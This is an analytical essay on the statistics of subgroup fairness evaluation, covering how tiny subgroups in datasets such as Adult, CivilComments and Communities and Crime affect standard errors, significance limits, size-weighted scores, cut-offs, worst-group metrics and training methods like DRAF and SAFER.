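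Group sizes explain much of the reversal. People aged 86 to 95 made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. If a quarter of them were high earners, their true positive rate depended on about four people. With an underlying rate of 0.60, the squared standard error for four people is 0.06. The variance gives each of the eight age bands equal weight, so these 15 people count as much as the 27% of the test set aged 26 to 35. Their band alone adds one-eighth of 0.06, or 0.0075, to the expected variance, as much as a real standard deviation of 0.09 between the bands would.

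After the correction, this test set is not enough to determine whether the model treats the age bands equally. Even a significant variance doesn't identify which group fares badly, so an auditor would still have to look at the individual groups.

The correction also subtracts too little for very small groups, which is a serious problem for Communities and Crime. It estimates each group's squared standard error as Y(1 − Y)/n, where Y is the measured rate and n is the group's size. On average, this estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true value, so it is 10% too low for a group of ten and 50% too low for a group of two. For a group of one, Y is always 0 or 1, so neither the correction nor the double correction subtracts anything. The smallest groups in the simulations had ten records, whereas at least 456 subgroups in Communities and Crime have only one.

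### The smallest group that a test can flag

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model treated a group like everyone else. If the group is small enough, even the most extreme possible result is not statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues derived this size limit for the parity gap as part of a new test that adapts to group size.

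Suppose a model gives 90% of all people a negative prediction. The worst it can do to a group of n people is to give all of them a negative prediction. If it treats the group like everyone else, the probability of this is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.9^n. A test at the usual 5% level that looks for gaps in both directions allows 2.5% for each, so it can flag the group only if

0.9^n ≤ 0.025, which means n ≥ log 0.025 / log 0.9 = 35.01

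The group therefore needs 36 members, all with negative predictions. Ferrara and colleagues give the limit as 35. The difference comes from their Bayesian test, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and in effect replaces 0.9^n with 0.9^(n+1). If 80% of all predictions are negative, the simple formula gives 17 and theirs gives 16.

A negative rate of around 80% is plausible for Adult, where about a quarter of people earn over $50,000. The smallest subgroup, with 38 people in the test set, is above the limit, so a test can flag it but may still miss a large disparity. With 38 people and an overall positive rate of 20%, the result is significant only if at most two of them get a positive prediction. If the model's true positive prediction rate for the subgroup were 10%, half the overall rate, the audit would miss the disparity about three times in four.

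The limit also depends on whether the model favours or disfavours the group. When 90% of predictions are negative, a group of two has a 0.01 probability of receiving two positive predictions, so two people are enough to show that a model favours a group. Showing that it disfavours a group takes 36 people. In CivilComments, the positive prediction, "toxic", is the harmful one, so over-flagging is easier to detect than under-flagging.

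If a model labels 30% of places in Communities and Crime "high crime", the probability that any one place gets that label is 0.30. A prediction for a single community therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level, and a group needs at least four members before a test could flag it for too many "high crime" predictions. Most subgroups in the dataset are smaller than that, so no test at this level could distinguish their parity gaps from chance, however large the gaps.

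Testing many groups raises the limit further. At the 5% level, 24 independent tests of a perfectly fair model have a 71% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen therefore apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which ranks the groups by the strength of the evidence. The strongest result must have a p-value below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. The table shows how the first of these thresholds changes the minimum size.

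| Negative predictions overall | Smallest group, single test | Smallest group, one of 24 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | 17 | 31 |
| 90% | 36 | 66 |
| 95% | 72 | 134 |

Sutariya and Petersen limit the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute. They would compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25, leaving out young men and older women. This works well for two or three attributes. But when the attributes are binary, the comparison group is always the single subgroup with the opposite value on every attribute. In Communities and Crime, nearly all possible subgroups are empty, so the comparison group will often be empty too.

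In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range of group sizes below the limit a "no-power zone". He leaves open how much data it would take to certify that a system is fair, which is harder than detecting an unfair one. The standard error gives a rough estimate for a single group. Showing that a group's positive prediction rate is within 0.05 of an overall rate of 0.20 would require about 250 members in the test set, even if the measured gap were exactly zero. At the same overall rate, the most extreme disadvantage becomes detectable with only 17 members.

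### A bound that covers every model at once

The calculations so far apply to one finished model on data it has not seen. Researchers who *train* a model to be fair face a different problem, because the gap they reduce on the training data may still be large in the population. Theorem 3.1 of Kim and colleagues bounds the difference between the training gap and the population gap.

The theorem uses a broader gap than parity. For each group, it considers a set of functions g that turn a model's prediction score into a number, and compares the average of g inside the group with the average outside it. The gap is the largest such difference over all the functions and all the groups. If the only function is "1 if the prediction is positive, otherwise 0", this is simply the largest parity gap between a group and everyone outside it. The theorem then uses the following quantities:

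- Δ is the true gap in the population, and Δₙ the gap measured on n records.
- |W| is the number of groups.
- m is the number of records in the smallest group, or outside the largest one if that is fewer.
- B is the largest absolute value that g can take.
- Rₘ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the available models and functions could fit m random coin flips. Flexible models have a higher value.

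With a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, every model in the chosen class satisfies

Δₙ − Δ ≤ 4Rₘ + 2B √( 2 log(2n|W|) / m )

The measured gap can exceed the true gap only by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size and grows very slowly with the number of groups.

The published proof bounds Δ − Δₙ, the reverse of the difference in the theorem, but the same argument works in both directions. Bounding Δ − Δₙ is more useful because it limits how far the true unfairness can exceed the unfairness measured on the training data. The proof first shows that the error in a gap is at most the error in the group's average plus the error in the average for everyone else. It then bounds each of these errors with a standard inequality. The permitted failure probability, 1/n, is divided among all 2|W| averages, so the number of groups appears only inside a logarithm.

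The slow growth matters most to Kim and colleagues, who conclude that a method can include a great many groups as long as none is too small. For a smallest group of 192 people in Adult, increasing the number of groups from 16 to 262,144 raises the square-root term by about 30%, while cutting the group to a quarter of its size doubles the term.

Whether the bound says anything about real subgroups is another matter. The functions that Kim and colleagues use give values between 0 and 1, so B = 1 and no gap can exceed 1. Rₘ is never negative, so dropping it can only make the bound look better. For a single group of 20 among the 1,994 communities, what remains is

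2 √( 2 log(2 × 1,994) / 20 ) = 1.82

This bound is vacuous because it only limits the error to 1.82, and the error can never exceed 1. Kim and colleagues nevertheless set the minimum group size for this dataset at 1% of the data, which allows groups as small as 20.

For Adult's smallest subgroup, with all 16 subgroups included, the term is

2 √( 2 log(2 × 48,842 × 16) / 192 ) = 0.77

With the whole dataset, a measured gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of up to 0.77. In a 60% training set, the subgroup has about 115 people and the term rises to 0.98. Even a group containing exactly half of Adult would have a term of 0.07, so the theorem could not guarantee an error below 0.05 for any group in the dataset.

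The theorem's figure of 0.77 for 192 people is an upper bound, and the actual error may be much smaller. For one fixed model with a positive prediction rate of 0.20, the standard error gives a 95% margin of about ±0.06 for 192 people. The theorem's figure is about 13 times as large because it must hold for every model in the class, every function g and every group at once, with much more than 95% confidence. A method's results could therefore carry over from training to test data far better than the theorem guarantees.

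Kim and colleagues argue that leaving small subgroups out of training is statistically sound because fairness on them in the sample does not guarantee fairness in the population. The premise is right, but by the same standard, many of the subgroups they keep have no useful guarantee either. The case that small subgroups give unreliable scores rests on the standard error, which measures the typical size of the error, because Theorem 3.1 only fails to rule out a large error.

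### Where the benchmarks break the assumptions

All of these results assume that the groups were chosen without looking at the outcomes. In practice, researchers often make choices during the analysis. Kim and colleagues tried seven minimum group sizes and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the validation data, so the groups their method covered depended partly on the data. The theorem needs only a small correction for this. Allowing for all seven options multiplies the number of groups by at most seven, which raises the figure for Adult from 0.77 to about 0.82.

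Choosing groups after seeing their scores does more damage, because a researcher who looks through 24 subgroups and tests only the worst has in effect run 24 tests. Sutariya and Petersen warn against this practice, known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). The same problem can arise in Communities and Crime if someone tries several cut-offs between "high" and "low" and reports the one that gives the clearest disparity.

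The standard error and the minimum group size also assume that the records used to measure the gap played no part in training or choosing the model. A separate test set meets this assumption, but the training data, which Kearns and colleagues used, does not. A method that reduces the gaps on the training records will usually make them look smaller than they are. Kim and colleagues' validation data has a milder version of this problem because they used it to pick both the minimum size and the best version of each model. Theorem 3.1 covers every model in the class, so it allows for training as long as the researcher fixed the class in advance.

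Independence is the hardest assumption to repair. Adult comes from a survey of households, so it may include two people who share a home, and probably a similar income. CivilComments has many comments on the same article, and Communities and Crime has neighbouring towns. If records come in clusters of k, and the correlation between two scores in the same cluster is r, a standard result from survey statistics says that n records provide only as much information as

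n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 comments from three articles, ten from each, and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives about 11. The margin for a rate of 0.20 would then be ±0.24 instead of ±0.14. The correlation here is only an illustration, and the true one will depend on the model as well as the data. But positive correlation always widens the margin, so for clustered records the minimum sizes and margins above are on the optimistic side.

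## How scoring rules treat small subgroups

An evaluation usually ends in one number for the whole model, so a researcher needs a rule for combining subgroup results, some of which are much noisier than others. The rule can determine which people the number describes. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 20% of the people in Adult, and compare its smallest subgroup with an invented large one:

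| Subgroup | People | Positive prediction rate | Parity gap | Parity gap × share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 192 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.0008 |
| Large | 9,768 | 18% | 0.02 | 0.0040 |

If the score is the largest parity gap, it comes from the subgroup of 192 people, none of whom get a positive prediction. If the researcher first multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the data, the score comes from the large subgroup, whose gap is a tenth as large. If the researcher leaves out every subgroup below 1% of the data, the 192 people don't affect the score.

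### Size weighting

Kearns and colleagues introduced the multiplication in the paper that named fairness gerrymandering. If a(s) is the share of all records that belong to subgroup s, then

size-weighted gap of s = a(s) × | p(s) − p |

The model's score is the largest size-weighted gap of any subgroup, and the model passes if the score is no higher than a chosen limit. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of all records that are in the subgroup and have the true label "no".

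Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reason for the weight, which is clearer after multiplying out the formula:

size-weighted gap of s = | (share of all records that are in s and get a "yes") − a(s) × p |

Weighting each gap by subgroup size makes every term a share of the whole dataset, so the error depends on the size of the dataset and not on the size of the subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that the measured size-weighted gap is probably close to the true one for every subgroup and every model in a class at once, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of records. They also show that the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each added attribute doubles the number of subgroups.

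Weighting each subgroup by its size doesn't make a small subgroup's own gap any easier to measure. Adult's smallest subgroup has 38 people in a 20% test set, and weighting cuts the margin of error on its gap from ±0.13 to ±0.0005. But it also cuts a true gap of 0.10 to 0.0004, so the gap is as hard to tell from noise as before. The overall score becomes reliable because the subgroup's noisy estimate now has little effect on it.

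In Communities and Crime, hardly any subgroup can have much effect on the size-weighted subgroup fairness score. Of the 1,180 subgroups that occur, 1,175 contain at most 19 of the 1,994 communities, so even a gap of 1 would give each a size-weighted gap of at most 0.0095. Any score above about 0.01 must therefore come from one of the other five subgroups, although this limit is less exact in a test set, where subgroup shares vary somewhat by chance. Each of the 1,175 sparse subgroups contains at least one community, so together they hold at least 59% of all communities. The score for this dataset thus mostly reflects five subgroups that hold a minority of the communities.

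The same thing happens in Adult, but less severely. Kim and colleagues report a size-weighted gap in true positive rates of 0.0565 for a model trained without a fairness constraint. An unweighted gap cannot exceed 1, so the subgroup that produced this score must include at least 5.65% of all high earners. If a quarter of the 192 people in the smallest subgroup earn over $50,000, they make up about 0.4% of high earners, which is too few to produce the score however the model treated them.

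*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) objects to size weighting on moral grounds. One of its criteria for a fairness measure, "minimal justice", requires that the standard not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. Size weighting fails this criterion because a group ten times smaller can have a gap ten times larger and still pass. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a group with half the data can have a gap of 0.02, a group with 10% can have a gap of 0.10, and a group with 1% can have any gap.

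The exemption often covers groups larger than 1% of the data. If a model gives positive predictions to 20% of people, the largest possible gap against a group is 0.20, which occurs when none of its members receives one. Under a limit of 0.01 on the gap multiplied by the group's share of the data, the model could deny positive predictions to every member of any group that makes up 5% of the data or less. Adult's five smallest subgroups each make up less than 2%.

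Himmelreich and colleagues also object that weighting by group size can discourage people from collecting data, because extra records from a badly treated group increase its weight. They imagine a model with an accuracy of 0.85 overall and 0.15 for one group. When the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If someone then collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises twentyfold to 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. They mistakenly print this value as 0.014, which understates their case by making the increase look only twofold.

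If the group grows to 20% of the data and the model still does so badly on it, overall accuracy falls from 0.85 to about 0.72, which narrows the gap to 0.57 and gives a weighted gap of 0.11. The weighted gap is still 16 times as high as before, although the model treats everyone the same way it did before. Under any limit between 0.007 and 0.11, the extra data would move the model from passing to failing.

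An auditor who knows each group's share of the population, from a census for example, can solve the incentive problem fairly easily by using those shares as weights, however many records each group has. This is consistent with Kearns and colleagues, who define a(s) as a share of the population and use the dataset only to estimate it. Collecting more data from a small group would then make the estimate of its gap more precise without raising its weight. Sampling everyone more heavily is harmless even when the weights come from the dataset, since it leaves the shares about the same.

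Population weights do nothing for minimal justice, so defending them there depends on the score's purpose. A size-weighted gap multiplied by the number of records gives the number of people whose predictions would have to change for the group to match the overall rate. In the opening example, that is about 38 people in the smallest subgroup and 195 in the large one. Someone with limited time to reduce unequal treatment might reasonably start with the 195. But these totals don't show the 192 people in the smallest subgroup how the model treats people like them. A group that makes up 0.4% of a dataset may also include hundreds of thousands of people once the model is used across a country.

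A newer measure uses the same size weighting in a different form. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of records to find the subgroup whose share differs most between them. An auditor can use it to compare the people a model accepts with those it rejects. In the gerrymandering example with 400 applicants, Black men are half of those accepted and none of those rejected, so the discrepancy is 0.50. Their size-weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125.

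The two numbers are linked by a formula that Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove:

subgroup discrepancy of s = size-weighted gap of s / ( p × (1 − p) )

In the example, 0.125 divided by 0.25 is 0.50. The two measures differ only in scale, because the divisor is the same for every subgroup. The same subgroup is therefore always worst under both, and small groups are at the same disadvantage. When a model accepts 20% of people, a size-weighted gap of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of 0.0625.

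The 2025 paper also gives a guarantee with explicit constants, which makes it possible to check how much the weighting helps. For a model that accepts 20% of the people in Adult, with four binary attributes, the true maximum discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most 0.10 with 95% confidence. This is a usable bound on the score, but it doesn't limit how the model treats the smallest subgroup, whose discrepancy could never be above 0.02 even if the model accepted all 192 of its members. The later paper acknowledges that neglecting small subgroups is a real inadequacy, but argues that it is still worthwhile to evaluate the subgroups one can.

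### A subgroup score of 0.1 and a marginal gap of 0.4

Size weighting has a further consequence that is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues present an example in which a model does well on subgroups but badly on a marginal group. There are two attributes, A and B, and ten records in each combination:

| Positive predictions | B = 0 | B = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
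| A = 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Total | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

The overall rate is 0.5. Each subgroup contains a quarter of the data and has a gap of 0.4, so the subgroup score is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But the marginal gap for attribute A is 0.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that subgroup fairness does not always imply marginal fairness.

The model is not fair to the subgroups, though. Every one of them is 0.4 away from the overall rate, exactly as far as the marginal groups. The subgroup score looks better only because it takes the largest *weighted* gap, while Kim and colleagues' marginal measure adds up the weighted gaps of the two groups. With the same rule on both sides, the supposed contrast disappears or shrinks:

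| Rule | Four subgroups | Two marginal groups of A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, no weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest size-weighted gap | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of size-weighted gaps | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without weights, the largest marginal gap can't exceed the largest subgroup gap. A marginal group's positive rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, with each subgroup counted in proportion to its size, so it can't be further from the overall rate than the worst subgroup's rate is. In particular, parity in all subgroups guarantees parity in all marginal groups.

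Small size-weighted gaps can add up to a marginal gap as large as their sum, which in Communities and Crime can have hundreds of terms. If a marginal group consisted of 300 communities, each the only one in its subgroup, and a model labelled all 300 "high crime" compared with 30% of communities overall, each subgroup would have a size-weighted gap of 0.0004. The marginal group would have a parity gap of 0.70 and a size-weighted gap of 0.11.

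Kim and colleagues are therefore right to check marginal groups separately when they use this score, but the check is needed because of the score itself, not because the two kinds of fairness conflict.

### Minimum-size cut-offs

Instead of giving small subgroups less weight, a researcher can leave them out. Kim and colleagues call a subgroup "active" if its share of the data is above a cut-off γ (gamma), and their training method enforces fairness only on active subgroups and on larger groups formed from one or two attributes. In symbols, the largest gap is taken over

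all s with a(s) > γ

and no weight is needed.

Their results give some support to the idea that fairness on a handful of training records does not carry over to new data. They sorted subgroups by size and compared each one's test-set disparity with and without fairness training. Large subgroups improved at every cut-off, and medium ones improved if the cut-off was not too high. Small ones did not reliably improve, even when the cut-off was low enough to include more of them. Leaving small subgroups out of training may therefore make little difference to their members. That is not a reason to leave them out of an evaluation, because they might be harmed even if this method can't remove the harm.

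Kim and colleagues tried seven values of the cut-off γ, from 0.001 to 0.30. For each, they trained models with fairness penalties of different strengths, plotted accuracy against subgroup fairness on the validation data, and kept the γ whose curve enclosed the largest area. They measured subgroup fairness in those plots by the largest size-weighted gap. This makes the procedure partly circular, because a γ that leaves out small subgroups can hardly score worse for doing so when those subgroups barely count in the score used to choose γ.

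The chosen values also differ between parts of the paper. The table gives each one with the number of records it corresponds to.

| Part of the paper | Adult | CivilComments | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | 0.01 (488) | 0.001 (3) | 0.01 (20) |
| Extra accuracy and fairness plots | 0.2 (9,768) | 0.05 (168) | 0.001 (2) |
| Test without marginal groups | 0.2 (9,768) | 0.2 (673) | 0.05 (100) |

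The last two rows come from captions that list the same four numbers in the same order (the fourth is for a Dutch census dataset) but name the datasets in different orders, so at least one caption is probably wrong. Which one is wrong matters because at most four of Adult's 16 subgroups could be active at 0.2, while 14 are active at 0.01.

For CivilComments, the main setting excludes hardly any subgroups. A cut-off of 0.001 in a selection of 3,365 comments is about three comments, so a subgroup of four would be active, even though on average less than one of those four would be in the test set. For Communities and Crime, the main setting leaves just five active subgroups. The method also covers up to 36 groups defined by one attribute and 612 defined by two, so any protection it gives most communities comes from these broader groups.

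New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and uses a percentage cut-off that has the same weakness as the 1% limit. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets an independent auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data when calculating impact ratios, which compare selection rates between categories. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about ±0.02. In an audit of 500 applicants, the auditor would have to include a category of ten people, whose selection rate would have a margin of about ±0.25 if the rate is 0.20.

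The research papers could copy the city's reporting requirement for excluded categories. According to the news site CIO Dive, the published summary must justify each exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can then see that the category exists and combine its numbers with those from other audits.

A cut-off based on counts is tied more directly to precision. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) requires at least 100 examples of each combination of identity and label in CivilComments, which keeps the margin of error for a rate of 0.20 within about ±0.08. Němeček and colleagues used a minimum of ten records in their 2025 experiments, which is much too low for precise estimates. The low minimum probably had little effect, since their datasets had 10,000 records or more and a group of ten would rarely have had the largest discrepancy.

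Jigsaw's Kaggle competition on the CivilComments data scored models on comments that mention psychiatric or mental illness, among other identities. *WILDS* dropped that identity because it had too few comments to estimate accuracy well. *WILDS* also reports that accuracy on it seemed higher than on the other groups, so it was unlikely to have been the worst. Checking this was sensible, but the result relies on the same sample that was considered too small to score.

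A cut-off of either kind treats nearly identical groups in opposite ways. Under the 1% limit, Adult's subgroup of 500 people would go from full protection to none if it lost a dozen records. Another of Himmelreich and colleagues' criteria, "consistent conceptualization", requires a measure to apply one idea of fairness without exceptions, but a rule that requires equality only for groups above 1% exempts smaller groups by design. Such a rule could also reward an organisation for holding less data on a group just above the line. The best defence of a cut-off is that its exclusions are explicit, whereas a size-weighted score appears to cover every subgroup.

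### Worst-group scores

The third approach gives every group the same say:

worst-group score = lowest accuracy of any group

*WILDS* uses this rule for CivilComments, counting toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each of the eight identities. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that the rule is useful because a model that does well even on its worst group is probably not treating the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. A group's size does not affect the score, so the rule meets the standard of minimal justice that size weighting fails.

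A worst-group score can expose serious failures. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, a classifier correctly labeled only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and flagged the rest as toxic. A worst-group score reports that figure unweighted, while a size-weighted score would multiply the shortfall by the group's share of the comments.

Counting every group equally gives noisy accuracy estimates from small groups as much weight as more reliable ones from large groups, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is on average lower than the true worst-group accuracy. To measure worst-group accuracy better, *WILDS* tripled the size of the test set and merged some of the original identities into larger groups. However, a model can fail on one of the merged identities without scoring low on the combined group.

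Worst-group scores are noisy even when the groups are large. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested whether better prompts could raise the worst-group score of a language model, Gemma 3 12B, on CivilComments. For each of the eight identities, they averaged the model's accuracy on 200 toxic comments with its accuracy on 200 non-toxic ones, so that it could not gain just by flagging more or fewer comments. The best of 36 prompts raised the score by 1.9 percentage points. In simulations of the same comparison where no prompt was truly better than the original, the best of the 36 gained 2.7 points on average.

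The identity of the worst group was no more stable. Comments that mention white people scored lowest in the actual data, but in fewer than half of the resampled datasets. All eight groups were the same size, so a shortage of records in one of them can't explain this. The original prompt's accuracy on comments that mention white people was 0.665, which has a margin of error of nearly ±5 points even with 400 comments. Several groups were close enough to swap places. With 38 people, as in the smallest Adult subgroup, the ranking would be far less stable.

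Dividing the data into more groups also makes improvements harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov showed this with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, by keeping the predictions fixed and sorting the examples into groups at random. 17 of 22 prompts had significant gains with all examples in one group, but none did with ten random groups, when each accuracy came from a tenth of the data. Adding attributes to a worst-group evaluation without adding records should make improvements harder to detect in the same way.

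A worst-group score can hide a real improvement as well as show a false one. On a dataset of toxic comments in six languages, Amharic initially had the lowest accuracy, and one prompt raised it by 6.1 points. German accuracy then fell slightly, within the range of chance, and became the new minimum. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Marchenko and Somov suggest reporting the change for the group that was worst at the start alongside the change in the minimum, which takes little effort and requires no new data.

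Himmelreich and colleagues propose to keep equal treatment of groups but build the uncertainty into the score. For a group of n people with accuracy m, they calculate

m ± 1.64 × √( m(1 − m) / n )

The "pessimist's" score is the lowest lower end of any group's accuracy interval, so we can be fairly confident that every group gets at least that accuracy. The "optimist's" score is the lowest upper end, which is the highest accuracy that every group could plausibly have given the data. Both scores measure whether predictions are good enough for each group, while parity measures whether they are equally good across groups.

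When Adult is divided by race, sex and decade of age, the two versions take their scores from very different groups. The optimistic score, 0.81, comes from 4,256 white men in their fifties. The pessimistic score, 0.69, comes from ten men in their sixties in the race category "Other". The formula implies that the model was right about 87% of the time for those ten, compared with 80% for the white men in their fifties, so the ten men set the pessimistic score only because there are so few of them.

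That score is a strange measure of the model, but it is useful for assessing the dataset and gives the developer a reason to collect more records on such men, since a larger n raises the lower end of the interval. The optimist's score can discourage collecting more data, because a small group's wide interval makes poor accuracy look tolerable until more data narrow it. Neither score works for a group of one, because the estimated error is then zero, and even the pessimist's formula gives a model perfect accuracy if it classifies the only member correctly.

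## Experiments that shrink subgroups on purpose

To test the theory about small subgroups, researchers can delete most of a subgroup's members and see what changes. The model then has fewer examples to learn from, so it may treat the group worse, and the evaluation has fewer records to score, so the measured gap is noisier. Most experiments of this kind don't separate these two effects, which makes their results hard to interpret.

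### Thinned subgroups in Adult

Kim and colleagues shrank subgroups to test DRAF (Doubly Regressing Adversarial learning for Fairness), the training method behind the cut-offs in the previous section. In adversarial training, a second model, the discriminator, uses the classifier's scores to predict whether a person belongs to a given group. If it predicts well, the classifier must be scoring that group differently from everyone else. Training then adjusts the classifier until the discriminator predicts poorly.

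This would normally take one discriminator per group, but DRAF uses a single discriminator and a list of weights, one for each group. Each person gets +1 for every group they belong to and −1 for every group they don't, and the discriminator predicts the weighted sum of these numbers from the person's score. Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the weights and discriminator that give the largest difference between groups. The second adjusts the classifier to reduce the sum of its prediction errors and λ times that difference, so a higher λ puts more emphasis on fairness.

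Kim and colleagues prove that this difference is at least as large as the largest gap of any single group, so reducing it limits all of the gaps. In their tests on CivilComments, nearly all the weight ended up on one group, so the bound was close to the largest gap. Increasing the number of possible subgroups from 16 to 16,384 raised the method's running time by only 27%.

Kim and colleagues compared DRAF mainly with REG, which penalises only marginal gaps, and GerryFair, a method by Kearns and colleagues that reduces the largest size-weighted gap. GerryFair's released code doesn't cover parity, so Kim and colleagues wrote their own version, and their results may not match what the original algorithm would achieve. On the full Adult dataset, all three methods had about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

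Kim and colleagues built SparseAdult to make the subgroups sparse. They kept 40 to 60 randomly chosen people from each of Adult's five smallest subgroups and discarded the rest. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their counts, with the same 20% test set as for Adult.

| People in Adult | People in SparseAdult | Share of SparseAdult | Expected in the test set | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
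| 192 | 46 | 0.10% | 9 | 146 |
| 233 | 54 | 0.12% | 11 | 179 |
| 500 | 57 | 0.12% | 11 | 443 |
| 789 | 59 | 0.13% | 12 | 730 |
| 964 | 60 | 0.13% | 12 | 904 |

Kim and colleagues plot accuracy against four fairness scores and report that DRAF does best, especially where marginal gaps are small. However, how a model treats the thinned subgroups barely affects any of these scores. The subgroup score is the largest size-weighted gap, and a subgroup with 0.13% of the data can't have a weighted gap above 0.0013, even if the model gets every member wrong. The other 11 subgroups average about 4,200 people, and a subgroup of that size passes 0.0013 with an unweighted gap of only 0.015.

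The other three scores are for groups defined by one or two attributes and also weight by size. The five thinned subgroups together have 276 people, or 0.6% of the data. Reversing the model's prediction for all 276 would change these scores by at most about 0.012.

So the advantage that Kim and colleagues report is on large groups. This is odd, because SparseAdult keeps 95% of Adult's rows and the methods performed equally well on Adult. The tiny subgroups are also unlikely to have made the competing methods perform worse, because REG ignores subgroups and GerryFair gives tiny ones almost no weight. Tiny subgroups are most likely to affect DRAF, because its penalty does not weight subgroups by size and Kim and colleagues lowered its cut-off to 0.1% of the data for this test. At that cut-off, at least four of the five thinned subgroups count as active, with around 30 training records each.

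The change in ranking might come from the new cut-off, or from chance, since the curves are averages over only five random splits. SparseAdult does show that DRAF can include subgroups of about 30 training records in its penalty without doing visibly worse on everyone else. This is a useful robustness check, but not evidence that DRAF treats the people in those subgroups more fairly.

The comparison on Communities and Crime has the same limitation, although the sparsity there is real. DRAF beat REG on both subgroup and marginal fairness. It beat GerryFair only on marginal fairness, with no reported advantage on subgroup fairness, which GerryFair was built to improve. When Kim and colleagues plotted the two kinds of fairness against each other, DRAF's scores stayed closest to a straight line, so one setting has a fairly predictable effect on both. This is useful in practice, but both scores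 mainly reflect large groups.

The paper's two versions provide an accidental test of how much the sparse subgroups matter. In the earlier version, Kim and colleagues set the cut-off for Communities and Crime at 1%, or 20 communities, which leaves five active subgroups. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, they set it at 0.1%, which excludes only subgroups with a single community and could leave up to 724 active. They report the same ranking of the methods in both versions. If both cut-offs are correct, training on hundreds of extra subgroups did not change the ranking, as expected given that the scores barely depend on those subgroups.

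### Results by subgroup size

Kim and colleagues' breakdown by size is more informative about small subgroups because it shows each subgroup's own gap. DRAF reliably reduced test-set gaps for large subgroups but not for small ones (see the previous section).

At every cut-off, the improvement for the smallest 30% of subgroups varied widely around or below zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that fairness on a few training records does not carry over to new data.

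That may well be right, but a noisy evaluation would produce much the same results. In Adult, the smallest 30% of subgroups are roughly the five that SparseAdult thins. Even before thinning, their positive prediction rates have margins of error of ±0.06 to ±0.13 on the test set. Comparing two models on the same people cancels some of this noise, but if DRAF had removed a true gap of 0.05 from the smallest subgroup, the test set would probably not have shown it.

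The problem is extreme in a subgroup with only one test record. If both models predict "yes" for 30% of all records, their gaps for that subgroup can only be equal or differ by 0.40.

Comparing each subgroup's training gap with its test gap would help distinguish the explanations. If DRAF had closed the training gap but not the test gap, the fairness would indeed have failed to carry over to the test data. If it had hardly changed the training gap, there would have been little improvement to carry over.

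### Penalising only the gaps that chance can't explain

If a penalty on tiny subgroups mostly acts on noise, one response is to make the penalty depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) does this with a training method called SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer) and tests it on a version of Adult with very little training data.

The method starts from a new fairness measure. For each group, take the 95% confidence interval around the gap between the group and everyone else. Then

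significant excess = the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or 0 if the interval contains zero

Suppose a model finds 70% of the high earners in a group and 85% of those outside it, a gap of 0.15. With 200 high earners in the group, the margin is about ±0.06, so the significant excess (the gap minus the margin, or zero if that is negative) is about 0.09. With 30 high earners, the margin is about ±0.16, so the interval contains zero and the significant excess is zero. The model's overall score is the average significant excess over all groups. The intervals come from the size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues, which gives a yes-or-no result for each group, whereas the excess also measures how far the gap exceeds the margin.

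During training, SAFER penalises roughly the part of each gap that exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A smooth gate controls the penalty, so the pressure on a gap is half its full strength at the threshold and less than 1% of full strength when the gap is 0.05 below it. A small extra term keeps a slight pressure on every group. SAFER also holds the threshold fixed during each update, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the estimate less certain instead of shrinking the gap.

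The usual standard error is zero when everyone in a group gets the same prediction, so even a group of three can look like overwhelming evidence of a difference. SAFER avoids this with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares how well the predictions fit one shared rate with how well they fit two separate rates. When a version of the method used the usual standard error on Adult, a few of the smallest groups, each with nearly identical predictions, accounted for almost the entire penalty.

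The main experiment trains on 10% of Adult, or 4,522 people, and tests on the other 90%. The protected attributes are race, sex, four age bands and whether the person was born in the US. The groups include every combination of one to four of these attributes, and about 228 groups have at least two people in the training data.

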